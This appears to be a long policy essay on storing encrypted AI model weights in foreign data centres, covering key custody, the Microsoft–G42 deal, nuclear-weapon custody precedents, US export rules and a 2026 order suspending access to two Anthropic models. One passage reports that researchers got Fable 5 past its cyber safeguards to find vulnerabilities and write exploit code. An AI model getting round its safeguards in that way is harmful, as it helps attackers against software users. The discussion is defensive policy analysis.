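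The two sides can do nearly all the slow work without the real weights. They can install the machines, vet the staff and rehearse the key release with a model that anyone can download. They can test the drives and the network with a file of random digits as large as the real weights. The developer can then send the real weights on the day the agreement is signed.

Early storage has one clear advantage if an emergency cuts a country's main cables. A satellite link carrying one megabit per second would take three months to transfer the weights but could deliver the decryption key almost instantly. A host that expects to need the model in a war might therefore have good reason to want the weights in advance. It would also have to accept that the building holding them could be a target. In March 2026, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE.

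### How a stored copy changes the bargaining

The developer can withhold the key as long as it is stored outside the host country and nobody in that country can use it. Keeping the key in the host region of a cloud company's key service, or giving a local employee the password, would not meet this condition. It is harder to say whether the developer and its government would still be willing to withhold the key after months of preparation.

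Once the encrypted weights are in the country, the host's negotiators need only ask for a 32-byte decryption key instead of a shipment, and they can present a refusal as bad faith. By then the host may have paid for a building and hired people to run the model. A home government that wants good relations may find it awkward to explain why all of this should go unused.

If talks go badly, the host can also delay returning or deleting the weights until it gets a concession on another issue. This threat has little force if the developer can destroy the only decryption key, because the host's copy would then be unusable. A developer that has lost track of the key may give in.

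The developer also gains some leverage. Codekeeper observes that customers who come to depend on an AI tool in their work lose the power to negotiate escrow terms. A host that designs a data centre around one company's model before settling the terms likewise loses bargaining power. Early storage can therefore hurt either side, and it is hard to predict which.

### The Microsoft and G42 agreement

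The closest commercial precedent is an agreement between Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. The two companies agreed on security terms before their governments had agreed on the transfers.

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. G42 would move its data platform to Azure. The companies called their security terms the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. The name is confusing because the agreement is between two companies, although they drafted it in close consultation with the US and UAE governments.

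Smith gave Reuters more details the following month. The Reuters report, carried by Free Malaysia Today as *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*, says that each company had to give security assurances to its own government, but that no direct agreement between the United States and the UAE governed the transfer of sensitive technology. The deal could later enter a second phase that included exporting model weights, but Smith gave no firm timetable for it. The deal needed the US Commerce Department's approval, though at the time no American regulation restricted the export of AI models. Smith called the department's provisions "informal" and said one could tell whether the commerce secretary approved of something.

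Microsoft had not settled how to protect the weights. Smith said that nobody could yet encrypt weights in use, and that promising methods were at least a year away. One option was a "vault within a vault", a physically separate area of a data centre that would house the chips and weights and have restricted entry. This resembles the enclosed rooms in the draft SL5 standard. It would keep out most of the building's staff, but would offer little protection against a host government that can send in the police.

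The agreement also required G42 to check its customers' identities and barred it from letting Chinese firms use Microsoft's technology to train models. If G42 broke the terms, Microsoft could impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London. Microsoft said arbitration there would let it avoid the UAE's courts and seize G42's assets in many countries.

These penalties are a serious deterrent for a company with international investments. They are less useful after a theft of weights, because paying them doesn't recover a copied file. They also apply to G42 and not to the UAE, whose national security adviser chairs the company. If the state took the weights, Microsoft would have a claim against G42, which might have had no choice.

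Some members of Congress were uneasy. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House foreign affairs committee, complained that Congress had not received a comprehensive briefing and said he feared Chinese espionage. The safeguards were not public, so outsiders could not judge whether that fear was justified.

### What the parties have signed and shipped since

The US government approved the first chip exports under the partnership in September 2024, for a data centre that Microsoft would operate. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reports, citing people familiar with the deal, that the licence barred Microsoft from admitting anyone who worked for the Chinese government or a company based in China. The licence also prohibited training models there for people from countries under American arms embargoes. G42 had promised to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei and had sold its Chinese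 investments. According to Bloomberg, a fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon took over those investments.

The governments agreed terms in May 2025, about a year after the companies. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* announced a partnership based on "joint commitments", with a one-gigawatt data centre as the first part of a planned five-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. According to the department, the UAE promised to prevent diversion and ensure controlled access, and the computing power was for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes the framework as a benchmark for securing AI models as well as chips and data.

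By November 2025, Microsoft had accumulated chips in the UAE equivalent to 21,500 Nvidia A100s under licences from the previous administration (Microsoft, 2025). New licences approved that September allowed the equivalent of another 60,400. In Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access* (2025), Smith said the company had been about to run out of computing capacity there. G42 was still waiting for its licences.

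Microsoft also wrote that it was using these chips to provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Unless Microsoft was forwarding users' requests to other countries, some of these companies' weights were probably in the UAE by then, since the chips need them to run the models. Some may have arrived before the governments announced their framework, since Microsoft had the older chips earlier. This suggests that closed weights can reach a new country through ordinary cloud business, without an announcement. The case would not count as pre-agreement storage, though, because the models were already in use, and the custodian would be Microsoft rather than G42.

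EnterpriseAM reports that by the end of 2025 Washington had approved G42's purchase of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. In February 2026, the company announced a framework for controlling the American chips in its data centres, according to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* (2026).

A US rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), allows the UAE government, G42, its cloud company Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, to receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. The permission for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the US government renews it or they "become U.S. companies", a phrase the rule does not define. The rule does not mention model weights.

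EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export control specialists had never seen such a condition. One possible explanation is that Washington wants leverage, since it could link each renewal to other demands. The UAE has its own leverage through its investments in American AI companies. If a temporary permission for chips can become part of a wider negotiation, a stored model probably can too. Making G42 a US company would also do little to physically secure weights in Abu Dhabi, because the UAE's police and courts would still have jurisdiction over the building that holds them.

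In early November 2026, the first part of the new campus was still due that year. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reports that it was unclear how far construction had progressed, and that the UAE was redesigning the rest of the campus as a network of smaller, better defended sites. The redesign would protect the service from missiles, but each additional site that ran a model would need its own copy of the weights. OpenAI has meanwhile signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

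Neither the July rule nor Microsoft's 2025 account mentions a transfer of closed weights to G42. The second phase that Smith described may still happen, or Microsoft may no longer need it, since the company can offer the models from its own data centres in the country.

### American nuclear weapons in allied countries

Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. After the Second World War, the United States wanted to store bombs close enough to strike the Soviet Union without letting host countries decide on their use. The Pentagon's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), now partly declassified, covers the arrangements the United States made.

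In the summer of 1950, President Truman approved storing atomic bombs in Britain without their nuclear cores, which they needed to produce a nuclear explosion. A bomb weighed about five tonnes, but one person could carry its core. The US Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, kept custody of the cores, and aircraft could bring them over in a crisis. Encrypted model weights can be stored abroad in the same way, with the key kept at home.

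Agreement on the use of the British bases came later, in January 1952, when Truman and Winston Churchill announced that any use of them in an emergency would be a joint decision. Complete American bombs arrived in Britain in 1954. American weapons arrived in West Germany in 1955, and an agreement that helped German forces train to use them followed in 1959. American troops kept custody of the warheads even after that agreement.

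By 1962 Canada had American Bomarc anti-aircraft missiles at its bases, but Prime Minister John Diefenbaker's government had not agreed to accept the nuclear warheads they were designed to carry. The State Department's official document series, *Foreign Relations of the United States*, covers the dispute. In January 1963 the department publicly contradicted Diefenbaker's account of the talks, and his government fell within a week. His successor, Lester Pearson, signed an agreement that August, and the first warheads arrived at the end of the year. The United States withheld the warheads until the agreement was signed, as planned. But the missiles were useless without them and had become a political issue, which put pressure on Canada to sign.

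American custody was also weaker in practice than on paper. In late 1960, members of a congressional committee toured NATO bases and found allied aircraft ready to take off with American nuclear weapons on board and very few American soldiers guarding them. On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, later known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in NATO. With these locks, someone who overpowered the guards would still need a code to use a weapon.

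The nuclear precedent supports withholding the essential part and making separate agreements on storage and use. It also suggests that a lock is more dependable than a few guards. In one respect, weights are easier to protect than those early bombs. A skilled team with enough time might have bypassed a mechanical lock, but having more time with an encrypted file doesn't help a thief guess its key.

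The comparison with bombs stored abroad fails mainly because weights can be copied. If the United States sent ten bombs to a base and brought ten back, the host had none, but a custodian that returns ten drives may have kept copies of all ten. Bombs also need regular maintenance, so a stolen one becomes less reliable with time, whereas an encrypted file can last as long as someone keeps copying it to new drives.

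In 1950, there was also a much better reason to store bombs abroad in advance than there is for model weights today. Moving dozens of five-tonne bombs across the Atlantic took time that an air force might not have had in a war, while a terabyte of weights takes 13 minutes to transfer.

### Talks that collapse after 200 days

Suppose that a developer wants to offer a one-terabyte model at a state-owned data centre abroad, and the two governments expect to sign an access agreement within two months. The developer immediately delivers two drives, each with an encrypted copy of the weights, but keeps the decryption key in its home country. Under a one-page letter, the files belong to the developer and the data centre will return the drives if the talks fail.

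The data centre backs up everything it stores to a second building once a week and keeps each backup for a year. Nobody thinks to exempt the new file, so by day 200 there are 28 backups as well as the two original copies.

On day 90, the host's engineers ask to test their machines with the real model. The developer refuses and provides an openly published model instead. On day 130, the developer releases a better model, and the host now wants that one. On day 200, the home government rejects the host's demand to let the host's intelligence service use the model, and the talks end.

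The data centre returns both drives within a week, as the letter requires, but the 28 backups remain in the second building. Unless the staff remember to delete them, the last will expire on day 561, a year after day 196, if the system works as intended. The developer doesn't know that the backups exist, and the letter gives it no right to look.

How serious this is depends on how the developer handled the key. If it used a separate key for the exported copies and kept the only copy of that key on an offline device, it can destroy the key on day 200 and make all 30 copies permanently unreadable, including any it doesn't know about. The developer can still use its own copy of the model, which has a different key. The only remaining danger is that someone copied the destroyed key earlier without being noticed.

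If the developer used the same key for its own archive, it can re-encrypt the archive with a new key, but it then has to find and erase every copy of the old one, including those on key servers, in backups and on staff computers. If it misses one, a thief could use that copy years later to open a backup abroad.

Agreeing to the test on day 90 would lead to the worst outcome, because the test would place readable weights in the memory of machines in the host's building. If someone defeated the machines' protection during the test, destroying the key on day 200 would be too late to protect the weights.

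Bargaining can also resume after the talks collapse. Suppose the host discovers the backups and offers to delete them in front of the developer's inspectors if the developer's home government approves a shipment of chips. A developer that destroyed the only key can ignore the offer, but one that shared the key has a reason to lobby its government to accept.

And if the talks had succeeded on day 200, the early shipment would have saved no time, because the host wanted the newer model.

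### Interim terms

A developer that still wants to store a copy early needs a written agreement before the drives leave. A contract with the custodian is not enough, because it doesn't bind the host's police, courts or intelligence services. The host government should sign at least a short letter accepting the same terms. The two governments would then have an agreement on custody while they negotiated one on access, much as the United States and its allies dealt with storing nuclear weapons separately from using them. The terms should cover six points:

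- Ownership: The encrypted file, every backup and anything derived from them belong to the developer. Storing them gives neither the custodian nor the host government a right to use the model, now or if the talks fail. The host government also agrees not to seize the file or treat it as security for a debt.
- Place of the key: The key stays outside the host country, in a device under the developer's control, and the developer uses it for no other copy. Nobody releases it for a test or demonstration before signature. If the access agreement will split the key among several parties, the developer creates the shares only after signature.
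- Entry: A list names the people who may enter the room, and two of them, one from each side, must be present. The terms also cover firefighters, customs officers and repair crews, who may need to enter at short notice. After an attack on the building, the custodian secures the drives and tells the developer within a day.
- Inspection: The developer can visit without much notice to count the drives, check their seals and compare the file's hash with the original. It can also examine the backup settings and the network records for that room. The custodian can check in turn that the developer's equipment does nothing except store the file.
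- Expiry: Storage ends on a fixed date, perhaps 90 days after delivery, unless both sides renew it in writing. If nobody acts, the file has to go. Without this rule, a stalled negotiation could turn into permanent storage, because neither side would want to be the first to call the talks dead.
- Return or destruction: When storage ends for any reason other than signature, the developer destroys the key immediately. The custodian then returns the drives, erases the backups and certifies in writing that it has done so. The key has to come first because no inspection can prove that the custodian has kept no other copy.

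## Export rules on weights and government orders to cut off access

A developer that stores weights abroad may need a licence from its own government, as well as a contract with the custodian and a letter from the host government. Export control laws require official permission before certain goods or technology go to a foreign country or person. Most developers of closed frontier models are American, so the rules that matter most here are the US Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces.

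### Four ways to export a file

For technology that needs a licence, the regulations cover four kinds of transaction. With weights, they would look like this:

- Export: A developer in California sends the file to a data centre in Abu Dhabi, over a cable or on a drive.
- Reexport: The data centre forwards the file to its branch in Singapore. American law still applies, although the file had already left the United States.
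- In-country transfer: The data centre passes the file to another company in Abu Dhabi.
- Deemed export: The developer shows the weights to a French engineer at its office in California.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, explains that releasing technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, known as a "deemed export", to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. American citizens and lawful residents are not foreign persons under this rule.

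A release has to reveal something about the technology. BIS wrote in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone is not a release. The technician in the first section, who could read the weights from a running server but hasn't, therefore has access in practice without having received an export. If he read them, he probably would have received one. Harvard Law Review describes access to the weights themselves as "probably a technology release", since weights and architecture together make up the whole working model.

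### Storing an encrypted copy abroad

Pre-agreement storage would usually not count as an export. Under BIS's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, a company can send or store technology or software abroad without exporting it if four conditions hold:

- The material is unclassified.
- It stays encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party gets the means to decrypt it.
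- The encryption meets a US government standard called FIPS 140-2, or its successors, or is at least as effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores it in a country that is under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

The sender and the recipient may be the same person, so a developer can send encrypted drives to a custodian in Abu Dhabi, keep the key in California and remain both. Even if the custodian copied the encrypted file, it would not receive any technology in the legal sense, because the ability to access properly encrypted material is not a release.

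The next section of the regulations, however, covers "access information" such as keys and passwords. A sender who knows that a key will release the technology needs the same permission to hand over the key as to hand over the technology itself. The legally important event is therefore the release of the key, not the delivery of the drives. The security risk also rises most when the key is released.

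The text does not settle how the exclusion applies when several parties hold shares of a key. One share of a two-of-three key cannot decrypt the weights, but a custodian and a host government with one share each could decrypt them together, and BIS might well conclude that third parties then had the means of decryption. A careful developer would ask BIS before distributing the shares. The conditions also do not mention trusted execution environments. A developer could argue that a model running inside sealed hardware abroad reveals nothing to anyone there, but the exclusion covers sending, taking and storing the weights, and does not mention running them.

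These conditions matter only if weights need a licence. For a few months in 2025, it looked as if the weights of the most capable closed models would need one.

### The diffusion rule of January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the diffusion rule. It tightened controls on AI chips and, for the first time, added model weights to the list of controlled technology, as item 4E091. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. Ten thousand chips, each running continuously at 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about 116 days to perform that many. The rule exempted published weights, which anyone abroad could already download.

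According to a legal briefing, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, the rule included an exception that let companies based in allied and partner countries receive such weights without an individual licence, subject to certain requirements. Eligibility depended on where the company or its ultimate parent was headquartered. The UAE was not on the list of allies, so G42 would have needed a licence for the weights that Microsoft was considering sending it.

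The rule also set security conditions for sites abroad where companies would keep controlled items. According to BIS, exporters had 120 days to comply with most of the rule but a year for three paragraphs of the annex on data centres. BIS stopped enforcing the rule well before that year ended in January 2026, so nobody had to meet those three conditions.

Cloud companies also worried that a foreign customer could rent American chips, train a model on them and download the result, which would amount to exporting a new set of weights. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* text added this situation to its list of warning signs for exporters. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that the rule presumed certain cloud services would lead to an unauthorised export of a controlled model, which effectively stopped providers from selling them to Chinese developers. It says the loophole appears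 to be open again now that the rule is gone.

### What governs weights now

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule. According to the law firm Thompson Hine (2025), officials were to stop enforcing it at once, and a formal notice and a replacement would follow. The department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation".

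Many accounts therefore call the rule rescinded, but a year later it was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. Commerce told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that it had only begun to rescind the rule and that the rule would stay in the Code until that process ended (GAO, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO classed the instruction not to enforce the rule as itself a rule under the Act, but BIS had not sent it to Congress.

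BIS does not enforce item 4E091, the entry that covers closed weights by name. Technology that falls under the regulations but is on no list can generally leave the country without a licence, unless it is going to an embargoed country or to a forbidden user or use. In practice, an American company could therefore send closed weights to most countries without applying for a licence. This is consistent with Microsoft offering closed models from the UAE with licences only for the chips. A later instruction to enforce 4E091 could presumably change this immediately, so a developer with copies abroad would be unwise to count on the current arrangement lasting.

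BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes these "is-informed" letters as a fairly regular tool for controlling exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters are private, usually concern particular customers, and often precede public rules. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent one that covered two AI models and all foreign nationals worldwide.

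### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

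At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to Bloomberg's report, carried by News Times (2026), Anthropic needed an individual licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models, including deemed exports. The requirement covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick did not explain why he imposed it.

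Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone that evening. Its other models kept running. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood that the government had acted because it believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow, that the software flaws found with it were minor and already known, and that other companies' models could find them too.

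The method came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and is one of the custodians of its models. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use the flaw. Anthropic later reported that every model it tried could reproduce that code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. This is a strong point if correct, but Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the government has not published its evidence.

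Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the government's fullest account a month later at a hearing of the House foreign affairs committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said, but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the government's testing body. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter and said the law did not require them to.

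On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), it lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in an annex, on the ground that suitable safeguards against diversion were now in place. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5, the model with the stronger safeguards, remained unavailable.

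Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick confirmed the change on X, writing that his department had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own measurement, blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing, and prompt warnings about serious ways around its safeguards.

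S&P Global describes the restriction as only partially reversed, possibly because not all Mythos 5 users regained access. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on wider access for its other partners, including those abroad.

### Whether using a model remotely is an export

The letter went further than the diffusion rule, which would have controlled the weights. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not the weights. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, says that treating a model as a controlled item and treating access to it as an export are both novel.

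Commerce relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other, in the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither provision obviously supports a rule that covers civilians in Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the risk from foreign military intelligence has some factual basis, given what the models can reportedly do, but finds no precedent for applying the second provision to every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

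Earlier practice suggests otherwise. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on its website in June. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give BIS power over remote access, and the bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

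The best argument for Commerce's reading rests on distillation, the training of an imitation on a model's answers. If enough answers can yield something close to the model, supplying them may be a slow way of releasing it. Harvard Law Review treats this argument as serious but points to a precedent against it in the regulations' treatment of ordinary software. Engineers can, with effort, work backwards from object code, the form a computer runs, to the source code a programmer wrote. The rule on deemed exports nevertheless excludes object code. It is therefore hard to see why a chatbot's answers should count as a release of weights just because someone could, with effort, use them to build a similar model.

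The essay also discusses a suggestion by Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, that a single answer from a model might itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to make a controlled item. This would avoid the dispute over what counts as a release, because an answer plainly reaches the user. But Lutnick's letter named the models, not their answers, and did not identify any item the answers would help make.

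Under the published rules, remote use of a model is not an export, but Commerce treated it as one. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Commerce lifted the order a week later, so the case may be moot and a court may never decide who was right. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could give future controls a firmer legal basis by publishing them under 0Y521, a temporary category for newly controlled technology, with technical criteria that every developer could read.

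### The copies in the cloud

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered Fable 5 to their customers. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it would "re-enable access" on all three platforms as quickly as possible, so the model had been shut down there too. It did not explain who had turned the model off on those platforms. On Amazon Bedrock, the developer cannot enter the accounts that hold its model, so either Amazon turned the model off at Anthropic's request or Anthropic has a way to do so that is not in the public documentation.

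Neither company has said what happened to the weights, but they most likely stayed where they were. The published parts of the letter restricted exports and transfers but did not order anyone to delete files. A copy that had reached a foreign data centre between 9 and 12 June had left before the restriction existed, and keeping it on the same drives would not seem to be a new export. Moving it to another company or country would have been a new export. On Commerce's reading, letting a foreign customer use it would have been one too.

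If that is right, the order took away the power to run the model, one of the six powers in the first section, and did not affect storage. It worked within hours because the companies that ran the servers obeyed, but it would not have stopped a thief from running a readable copy on their own machine.

### The British institute loses access and regains it

Governments as well as customers can lose access to a model in this way. Britain's AI Security Institute had for years tested American models before their release, and Anthropic names it among the organizations that tried to break Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had judged them secure.

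The administration reversed its decision within weeks. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute would be able to test the most powerful models before release, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. Narayan had lobbied for the reversal, according to the *Telegraph*, and he gave some of the credit to a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers had talked to technology executives. He was confident about the latest generation of models, but when discussing how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

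The reports mention no licence requirement or other legal basis for the September request. It seems to have worked because two companies that deal constantly with Washington chose to comply. The institute or the developers could at least have challenged a formal order.

A copy of the weights in London would not have helped much either. The institute could have kept testing a model it already had, but the request concerned models it had not yet received. Custody protects a country against losing access to the models it has, but a developer or its government can still refuse to provide newer versions, which soon matter more.

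### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

The order that Donald Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter, was supposed to make such matters voluntary. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires several agencies to design a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, and the framework for up to 30 days of early government access, both within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, would use the classified process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the access framework, a developer can also ask whether its model is covered and help to choose the trusted partners that receive the model next.

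The order states that none of this authorizes compulsory licensing, but that statement applies only to the section it appears in, and export law is a separate source of power. In July, Kessler told the House committee that companies that skip the voluntary review have learned that BIS has other ways to restrict their models, according to S&P Global. Developers that saw a competitor lose its two best products on a Friday evening may not regard the 30 days as optional.

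The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model and provides no new money. It also warns that federal systems would accumulate sensitive details about models and become a target. This warning would apply more strongly if agencies stored weights, which the order leaves open because it refers to "access" without specifying whose machines the model would run on.

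The White House finished the framework in August but had not published it by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and lists what outsiders do not know, including which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The most serious uncertainty for custody abroad is about foreign governments. The British reversal shows that developers can share models for testing when the White House agrees. It does not show whether a developer needs that agreement every time, whether countries with less influence in Washington can get it, or whether the same terms would apply to storing a copy as to testing through an interface. A developer negotiating access with a host government may therefore not be free to keep its promises, and the host may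 not be allowed to see the rules that bind the developer.

### The case for and against such powers

One argument for a power to cut off access is that a developer can misjudge its own safeguards, and the harm from a model that helps attackers break into hospitals or power grids would fall mostly on other people. Another is that intelligence agencies may know about a threat that they cannot explain to the company. An order can also take effect much faster than legislation, which takes years. The June letter took effect the same evening. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that it acts under a statute, through a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

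Closed models are also easier to control this way than most software. Solicitors Journal (2026) compares the episode with the 1990s, when the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption. That failed because the software was soon freely available everywhere, and the restrictions then hurt American companies without protecting anyone. A frontier model, by contrast, needs a data centre to run, and its developer supplies it as a service that the developer can switch off. Solicitors Journal doubts that these differences will last, because openly published models keep catching up, usually within months, and need less hardware. If so, a cut-off gives only temporary protection, although a few months to repair vulnerable software could be very valuable.

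Most of the objections concern how the government used the power. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone. In a letter of 18 June, members of the House had already said the order appeared to be a significant new use of export powers, with consequences for the whole industry (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). Secrecy also makes errors hard to find. If Anthropic is right that far weaker models could do what alarmed the government, a day of joint testing beforehand might have made the order unnecessary, and a public standard would have let others judge whether it was justified.

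The order was also badly matched to its stated aim of keeping out foreign spies. Its nationality test shut out Anthropic's own engineers, Canadian paralegals and, because nobody could apply the test, every American. Axios notes that the loss of access weakened allies' cyber defences. A licence requirement limited to the countries named in the cited regulation would have been easier to defend in court, though it would have kept out fewer spies, and users can disguise their location.

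Customers bore most of the losses. Solicitors Journal says that AI companies' standard contracts usually treat a government order as an event beyond the supplier's control, so the supplier doesn't have to provide the service but the customer often still has to pay. It advises large customers to negotiate for notice, a lower price or a right to end the contract, and above all to avoid building anything critical around one model.

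RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary written during the suspension, argues that Lutnick's order and Executive Order 14409 could push other countries to build their own models or rely more on openly published ones, including Chinese ones. It criticises the American threshold for being classified, whereas the European Union's power to evaluate models rests on a published law. It does not object to governments examining models or to giving different users different levels of access.

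A country that still wants an American closed model now has a reason to insist on a copy that keeps working whatever the US government decides. That copy would have to run without the developer's key server or regular renewals, because an order to the developer could stop both. It would therefore lack the controls that make it reasonable for a developer to send weights abroad.

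## Which controls still work in another country

A host government wants a copy of the model that nobody abroad can turn off, but the developer wants to keep controls that the host country can't remove. Some controls, such as encryption, work the same way everywhere. Others depend on people and equipment under the host government's authority, so they are reliable only if that government keeps its promises.

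### What each control depends on

Encrypted weights are equally hard to read in any country, so a government that wants to read them will go after the key. The simplest way to get a key is to order someone to hand it over. Under Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, for example, a person who refuses a valid order to disclose a key can go to prison. But an employee who has never had the key and cannot obtain it has nothing to disclose, so a developer should keep the key from its own staff in the host country as well as from the custodian.

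Key release requires a chip that can resist attack by its owners, a broker outside the country to check the machine's attestation, and a connection between the two. The host government can cut the connection, which stops the model at the next renewal without exposing the weights. It can also give specialists access to the machine and unlimited time to attack the chip. If the developer moves the broker into the country to improve reliability, the government can try to take over the broker too.

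A limit on outbound data is designed to stop a thief who has to copy the weights over the network. It doesn't stop a host government, which can send someone to collect the drives. The limit still helps against foreign hackers if the custodian maintains it.

Guards can hold off burglars until the police arrive, but they cannot lawfully keep out police who have a warrant. Vetting staff also requires the government's help. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that an American company may not discriminate against non-citizens unless the US government requires it to. Abroad, the company has to follow the host country's employment law and ask the host government for criminal and security records. The host's intelligence service can then recruit someone the host has helped to clear.

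Audit rights depend on the auditors getting visas and permission to enter the building. Contracts are easier to enforce abroad, because courts in most countries enforce foreign arbitration awards under the 1958 New York Convention. A developer that wins an arbitration in London can pursue the custodian's assets in other countries, as Microsoft planned to do if G42 broke its terms. But if a local court orders the custodian to surrender a machine, the custodian will usually obey and argue later that it had no choice.

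| Control | What travels unchanged | What needs the host government's help | What the host government can override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | The strength of the cipher, if the key stays abroad | Permission to use strong encryption, where local law restricts it | The secrecy of any key inside the country |
| Key release | The broker's checks, if the broker stays abroad | A reliable connection and customs clearance for the hardware | The connection, and the chip's protections if its specialists can defeat them |
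| Outbound limit | The time a given file needs at a given speed | Protection for the cables and equipment | The whole limit, by removing the device or carrying out the drives |
| Guards and locks | The design of the room | Licences for guards and a police response to intruders | The right to refuse entry |
| Staff vetting | Checks on employees whom the developer sends from home | Criminal and security records for local staff | Local employees' duty of secrecy |
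| Audit rights | Remote checks of signed evidence from the hardware | Visas and access to the site | Visits, by refusing entry to inspectors |
| Contract | Claims on the custodian's assets in third countries | Local courts that enforce the terms | Any term that conflicts with local law |

The host government's help is valuable even though it could misuse its position. Most would-be thieves are criminals, competitors or other countries' spies, and a host government that wants to keep them out can do so much better than a private company. The developer has to judge whether this protection justifies the added exposure to the host government.

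### A close ally

Britain is about as good a host as an American developer could find. Belfield notes that the United States already shares highly sensitive intelligence with its closest allies, who have reassured it about their security. The British government could vet the staff, put the machines on a classified site and prosecute anyone who leaked the weights. Nearly all the controls in the third column of the table would be available.

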